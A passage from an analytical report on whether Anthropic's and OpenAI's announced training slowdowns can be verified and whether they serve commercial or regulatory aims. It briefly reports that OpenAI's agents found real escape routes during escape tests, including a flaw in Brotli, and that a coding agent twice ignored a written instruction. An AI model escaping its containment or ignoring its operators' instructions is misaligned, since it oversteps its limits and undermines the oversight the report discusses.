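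METR's visit can't confirm this, because it ended on 29 October, before the run was due to begin. Evaluators who were inside Anthropic in December and January could confirm it from job records, and could check the 14-day wait by looking for capability research that used a new model too early. Tech Trenches complains that the essay doesn't say anyone will make these checks, and compares the rule to the written instructions it gives its own coding agents, one of which twice ignored an instruction in capital letters.

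Checking the wait would require judgement as well as access. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. An experiment that makes a model more reliable could count as safety or capability work, and a team in a hurry would have a reason to call it safety. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that evaluators at either company have received the full access they were promised, since both companies have intellectual property to protect.

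OpenAI's September pause is slightly easier to check. Outsiders can confirm at least one result of the escape tests, the flaw in Brotli, because Brotli's developers published a record of it. They still have to take OpenAI's word for the dates of the pause and for most of the repairs. METR's agreement to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run could improve this, but OpenAI signed it after training had resumed.

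### Whether the slowdowns serve other aims

Critics were already accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself, before any of these slowdowns. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said its warnings were part of a strategy "based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging from long experience of corporate claims that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark meant what they said. That is one reporter's impression, and even sincere people can support rules that help their company.

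The accusation came up again after the November essay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article, reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that requirements only companies with many lawyers can meet would let the established labs write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei's proposed law would spare most start-ups because it would apply only to developers at or near the frontier. But Le Pogam's argument has some force, because the law would still burden a company trying to reach the frontier with much less money than Anthropic.

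Other parts of the proposal would burden Anthropic. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he says companies that follow the federal rules should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that only wanted convenient rules would probably have asked for the opposite on both.

Tech Trenches says that Anthropic asked for the opposite on the first point. Citing Politico, it describes a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, and let the government seek to halt a model only when there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. After the draft became public, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the language on state rules. If this second-hand account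 is accurate, it is the most serious evidence that Anthropic's private and public positions differed. The later essay could reflect a change of mind or a response to being caught.

The accusation that the essay had a commercial motive rests mainly on its timing. The essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. By then Anthropic had already raised its $81 billion, and the prospectus had listed the delay as a risk. An essay meant to raise the offering price would have been more useful a month earlier. But executives and staff who own shares still benefit from a higher share price, and a reputation for safety may attract large customers.

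ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches notes that funds tracking a major index had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the essay. The price does suggest that a six-week delay didn't alarm investors.

Rivals' behaviour suggests that waiting was risky. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last one ranked first on an index of coding agents, a market where Anthropic earns much of its money. Scripps News quotes Amodei as saying that holding back models had led to "costly delays". He would have an interest in saying so, but a delay that let Google take the lead in coding seems unlikely to have been a way to make money.

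OpenAI's September pause is harder to explain as a publicity exercise, because its own agents then found real ways out. OpenAI was already under investigation and its critics were watching closely when it paused, so continuing to train might have harmed the company more than stopping. The repairs would have been useful even if its motives were entirely commercial. Motives matter more for the laws that the two companies are asking for, because those laws would also bind their competitors.
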